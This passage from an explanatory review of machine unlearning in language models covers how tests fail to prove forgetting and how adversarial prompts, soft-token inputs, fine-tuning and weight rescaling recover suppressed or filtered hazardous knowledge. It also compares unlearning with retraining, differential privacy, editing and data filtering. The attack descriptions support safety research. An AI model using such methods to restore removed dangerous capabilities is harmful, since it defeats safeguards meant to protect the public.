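Testers can't try every prompt, so they work from a sample. Suppose they draw 1,000 prompts at random from some source and see no leaks. If a proportion p of all prompts from that source leak, the chance of seeing none in the sample is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The testers can be 95% confident, then, that no more than about 3 in 1,000 such prompts leak. In a million prompts, that still allows about 3,000 leaks. The bound also applies only to prompts from the same source, and an attacker would choose different ones.

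Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how much this matters. They also described the study in a November post on Microsoft's research blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They used four methods, including the NPO variants SimNPO and AltPO, to remove two TOFU authors from a small Llama model, then had another language model write adversarial prompts. The recovery rate is the share of replies that revealed enough of the correct answer to count as a leak.

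| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The three methods with forget quality above 0.9 reduced recovery by only 12 to 15 points. Their high scores were weak evidence because a high forget quality means only that a statistical test failed to find a difference, and 40 questions about two authors gave the test little data. Ordinary questions in seven other languages exposed the facts in only 2.95% of replies, although the team measured leaks differently in that test.

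The recovery rates may overstate how much knowledge survived. Gupta and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original but not with a model that had never been trained on the authors, which would also get some answers right. Their published example of a successful attack recovers the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name.

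A language model also judged the replies. A person checked ten of them and agreed with the model on seven. The model had counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks and had missed one real leak, which it scored at 0.190, just below the threshold of 0.2.

In the survey, Liu and colleagues doubt that language models are reliable judges, though the group used them as judges for both SKU and MLLMU-Bench. In MLLMU-Bench, GPT-4o rated the factual accuracy of answers from 1 to 10. Experts reviewed its ratings on 100 questions and revised its instructions until they were satisfied. This improved the instructions but didn't measure how often GPT-4o misrates new answers. The lowest rating also covers both nonsense and factual errors, so a model that produces gibberish appears to have forgotten extremely well.

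A Chinese news article by 王 (2026), *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, describes what Shi Zenglin's team at Hefei University of Technology saw after applying an existing unlearning method to a model. The model repeated a single word when the team asked which city someone lived in, and gave the same word when they asked about the hair colour of a person in a photograph. The team's own benchmark therefore scores coherence separately. Shi also warned that a model that answers "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse.

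### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge in the model itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of the AI company Anthropic did this with models that other groups had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer to a multiple-choice question, rather than having it choose A, B, C or D as in a standard test.

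A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some unlearned models had scored close to 25% on the standard test, the score expected from guessing. When the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state in several models, some suppressed answers returned to first place.

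Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Restoring neurons gives better evidence of this than a successful prompt does. A few dozen neurons could hardly have held all the recovered answers by themselves, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the rest of the model. The nine models that did not show the pattern may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it in a form this test does not detect.

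One objection to tests that retrain a model or give it elaborate prompts is that they can supply the knowledge they appear to find. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to common attacks. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) questions one powerful attack that uses soft tokens, which are numerical inputs that need not match any real words. An attacker with enough freedom to adjust these inputs may be able to make the model produce text it never learned.

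A 2024 experiment, which 新智元 also describes, avoided much of this problem. The researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other removed facts that no one could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The result bears on Liu and colleagues' suggestion in the survey that later updates could undo unlearning and that adversarial prompts could get around it. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on related material might accidentally restore hidden knowledge.

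According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppressed behaviour from real forgetting, and no standard benchmark includes an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method.

Even real removal of a fact may not be enough, because a model can sometimes infer it from others it retains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, criticise existing methods for treating facts as isolated. A model that has lost the name of someone's employer may still retain the person's job title, office address and colleagues. To keep the employer secret, the developer might also have to remove some of those facts, including facts about people who never asked for deletion.

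## Unlearning compared with other safety and privacy methods

Tests on a finished model can't prove that it has lost a fact, let alone that it can't infer that fact from other facts. Some other methods avoid this problem by controlling what goes into training or how training works. The most direct is to delete the data and train a new model.

### Retraining and sharding

Retraining guarantees that the deleted data have no influence on the new weights, but it requires a full training run. In the MLLMU-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive and add that a developer would struggle to make sure all the sensitive data had been left out.

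SISA, the sharding method that Bourtoule and coauthors published in 2021, reduces the computation needed for retraining by training a separate model on each shard of the data and combining their predictions. The reduction is smaller when many people request deletion at once. With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data, but 20 deletions scattered at random affect about 64% on average, because 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

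In the survey, Liu and colleagues accept SISA's guarantee but judge the method infeasible for generative models because it requires storing, retraining and running so many of them. Kumar and coauthors adapted it by leaving a pretrained language model fixed and sharding only the data for small added modules, which increase memory use by 1 to 5%. The guarantee then covers the data for those modules but not the pretraining text, which is most of a language model's training data.

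Even full retraining does not guarantee what a model will produce. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include personal photographs that show the character.

### Differential privacy

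Differential privacy limits in advance how much any single record can affect a model. It uses the same pair of inequalities as approximate unlearning, but compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it. The usual technique, DP-SGD, caps how far each example can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise. Some people argue that no one's data needs to be unlearned from such a model, since the model barely depends on any one person's data.

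In the MLLMU-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues dismiss differential privacy as impractical for generative models because it needs too much computation and makes the models less capable. About a year later, Google released a one-billion-parameter language model, described in *VaultGemma* (2025), whose entire pretraining was differentially private, with ε at most 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the tiny allowance δ, adding or removing one passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

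The team also tested for memorized text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had produced some.

VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. On an easy science test, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. The team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. So "impractical" was too strong for a small model, but Liu and colleagues were right about the damage to general ability.

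VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to individual passages rather than to people. The training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the standard bound rises to e¹⁴, or more than a million, which offers almost no protection. The guarantee is similarly weak for someone whose address appears on many web pages.

Differential privacy is the wrong tool for dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn a widely published technique without depending on any one document. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns developers against treating a privacy guarantee as a substitute for checking content safety. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD protects against someone who has the weights, while users of a deployed model usually see only its outputs. That extra protection matters most for models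 with public weights, such as VaultGemma.

### Model editing

Liu and colleagues note in the survey that model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, has a more predictable result than unlearning. An edited model should give one specific new answer, but an unlearned model might refuse, change the subject or say something else harmless.

Unlearning and model editing overlap when a developer uses editing to erase a fact, and researchers test both for locality and generalizability. Editing usually changes little of the model and takes little compute, though finding the right part to change can be hard. It does not guarantee that the old fact is gone from the weights.

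Editing a model is better suited to correcting wrong information than to removing private information. Virginia's privacy law gives people a right to have their data corrected as well as deleted. A wrong date of birth can be replaced with the right one, but someone who wants an address kept private has no replacement to offer.

### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Jiang and coauthors present unlearning as an alternative that takes fewer resources. Liu and colleagues write in the survey that RLHF needs many professional annotators and hours or days of heavy computation. They say unlearning needs only examples of bad behaviour, which users and testers can report, and about as much computation as fine-tuning.

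Their own method, SKU, only partly fits this description. Its bad examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which the survey describes as 30,000 expert comparisons with safety labels. Unlearning is supposed to avoid this kind of annotation, although developers can reuse a public dataset at no extra cost. SKU also needed normal prompts, which came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

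The SKU paper doesn't measure the saving either, because Liu and colleagues compared SKU with fine-tuning and other unlearning methods but not with RLHF. Unlearning plausibly takes less work, since marking an answer as harmful is easier than ranking several, but the experiments don't show how much less or whether the result is as good. RLHF also shows a model what to say instead, which can be an advantage, as it was for fine-tuning in the group's work on bias.

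Unlearning and alignment training differ little. NPO, an unlearning method, is preference training that uses only the rejected answers. Bogen's group argues that adjusting a trained model to suppress certain outputs is closer to alignment techniques, such as RLHF, than to removing data.

Attackers can get around trained refusals with clever prompts or fine-tuning, and a few steps of fine-tuning also defeat current unlearning methods, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026).

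### Filtering the training data

A developer who has not yet trained a model can leave the unwanted text out of the first training run, which costs little and gives much the same result as retraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some flagged documents to a classifier, which used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous material, with no clear loss in unrelated subjects.

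The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly failed even when models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

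Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. They did well on the same kind of question when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering was also about ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, although a model might be expected to need some knowledge of a subject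 to recognise what to refuse.

A newer method combines filtering with unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. The middle columns show the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse predictions. The last column shows how much medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

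| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, the model unlearned with RMU showed the least medical knowledge, but it then caught up almost as quickly as the model that used only document filtering. The DETER model took about 20 times as long as the filtered one. Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but it did little general harm when Glarou and Jaggi mixed it into pretraining.

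Twenty times as long is still short, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining at about 20 training tokens per parameter. The difference from the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments may come from what was measured. O'Brien's group tested knowledge of specialised facts, while predicting medical text also depends on vocabulary and style, which a model may pick up sooner. On medical questions, DETER's model still scored lower than the document-filtered model at the end of a longer attack.

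A filtered model can't have stored documents it never saw, but it may still learn them quickly later. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training examples after 293 updates. When the researchers rescaled some of its weights before the updates, it reached 69.3%, about the same as an unfiltered model. The rescaling took a single pass over those weights and no extra training.

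Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without data from viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. As of October 2026, however, nobody had tested how well filtering in such models withstands fine-tuning, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

If a developer has yet to train a model, there is better evidence for filtering out known hazards than for unlearning them later. Filtering can't help a person who asks for deletion after training.

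### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Filtering and unlearning both require someone to decide which knowledge is dangerous. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that dangerous knowledge often can't be cleanly separated from harmless knowledge. A model that has lost one way to make a toxic chemical may work out another from ordinary chemistry. Removing the ordinary chemistry would make the model useless to students and chemists.

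Removing knowledge can even make a model less safe. A model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities can't easily recognise them in the code it writes or reviews. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest controlling who can use such knowledge, so that a security professional gets help that an anonymous user doesn't.

The survey's forget set consists of unwanted outputs. This works well for a threat or a leaked salary, but less well for an explanation of a chemical reaction, which may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. The survey doesn't list this problem among the main challenges, which include copyright, missing theory and entanglement.

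### What the law asks for

Bogen, A. Feder Cooper and their coauthors (NeurIPS 2025) distinguish three aims that researchers often confuse: removing the influence of particular training data, suppressing certain outputs, and satisfying a law or policy. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

Lawyers still dispute whether the European right to deletion, also called the right to be forgotten, applies to trained models, though researchers often assume it does. If the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, stopping the model from repeating the data may not be enough. In other cases, the law may require only suppression. In 2019, the EU's highest court held that Google had to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, but not necessarily from its underlying storage.

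Suppression can also conflict with deletion, because a filter that blocks a person's address may need to keep a record of it. Copyright adds a further difficulty because courts have no formula for deciding when a new work is too similar to an old one, and the law may permit a parody but forbid a copy that uses the same character.

In the survey, Liu, Jiang and colleagues concede that the goal of copyright unlearning is unclear and that comprehensive theoretical guarantees for generative models don't yet exist. They suggest looking for links to differential privacy. The main theoretical result they cite, the proof about NPO, concerns how slowly a model collapses, not whether it has forgotten anything.

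Jiang's group is more confident about privacy, writing that after a deletion request, sensitive data "can be safely removed from the generative models using unlearning approaches". Barez and colleagues also consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the data are specific and identifiable, but they note that the law treats deletion as all or nothing while tests give only probabilities. On the group's own benchmark, no method came close to erasing the fill-in answers, which gives little support to the claim that data can be safely removed.
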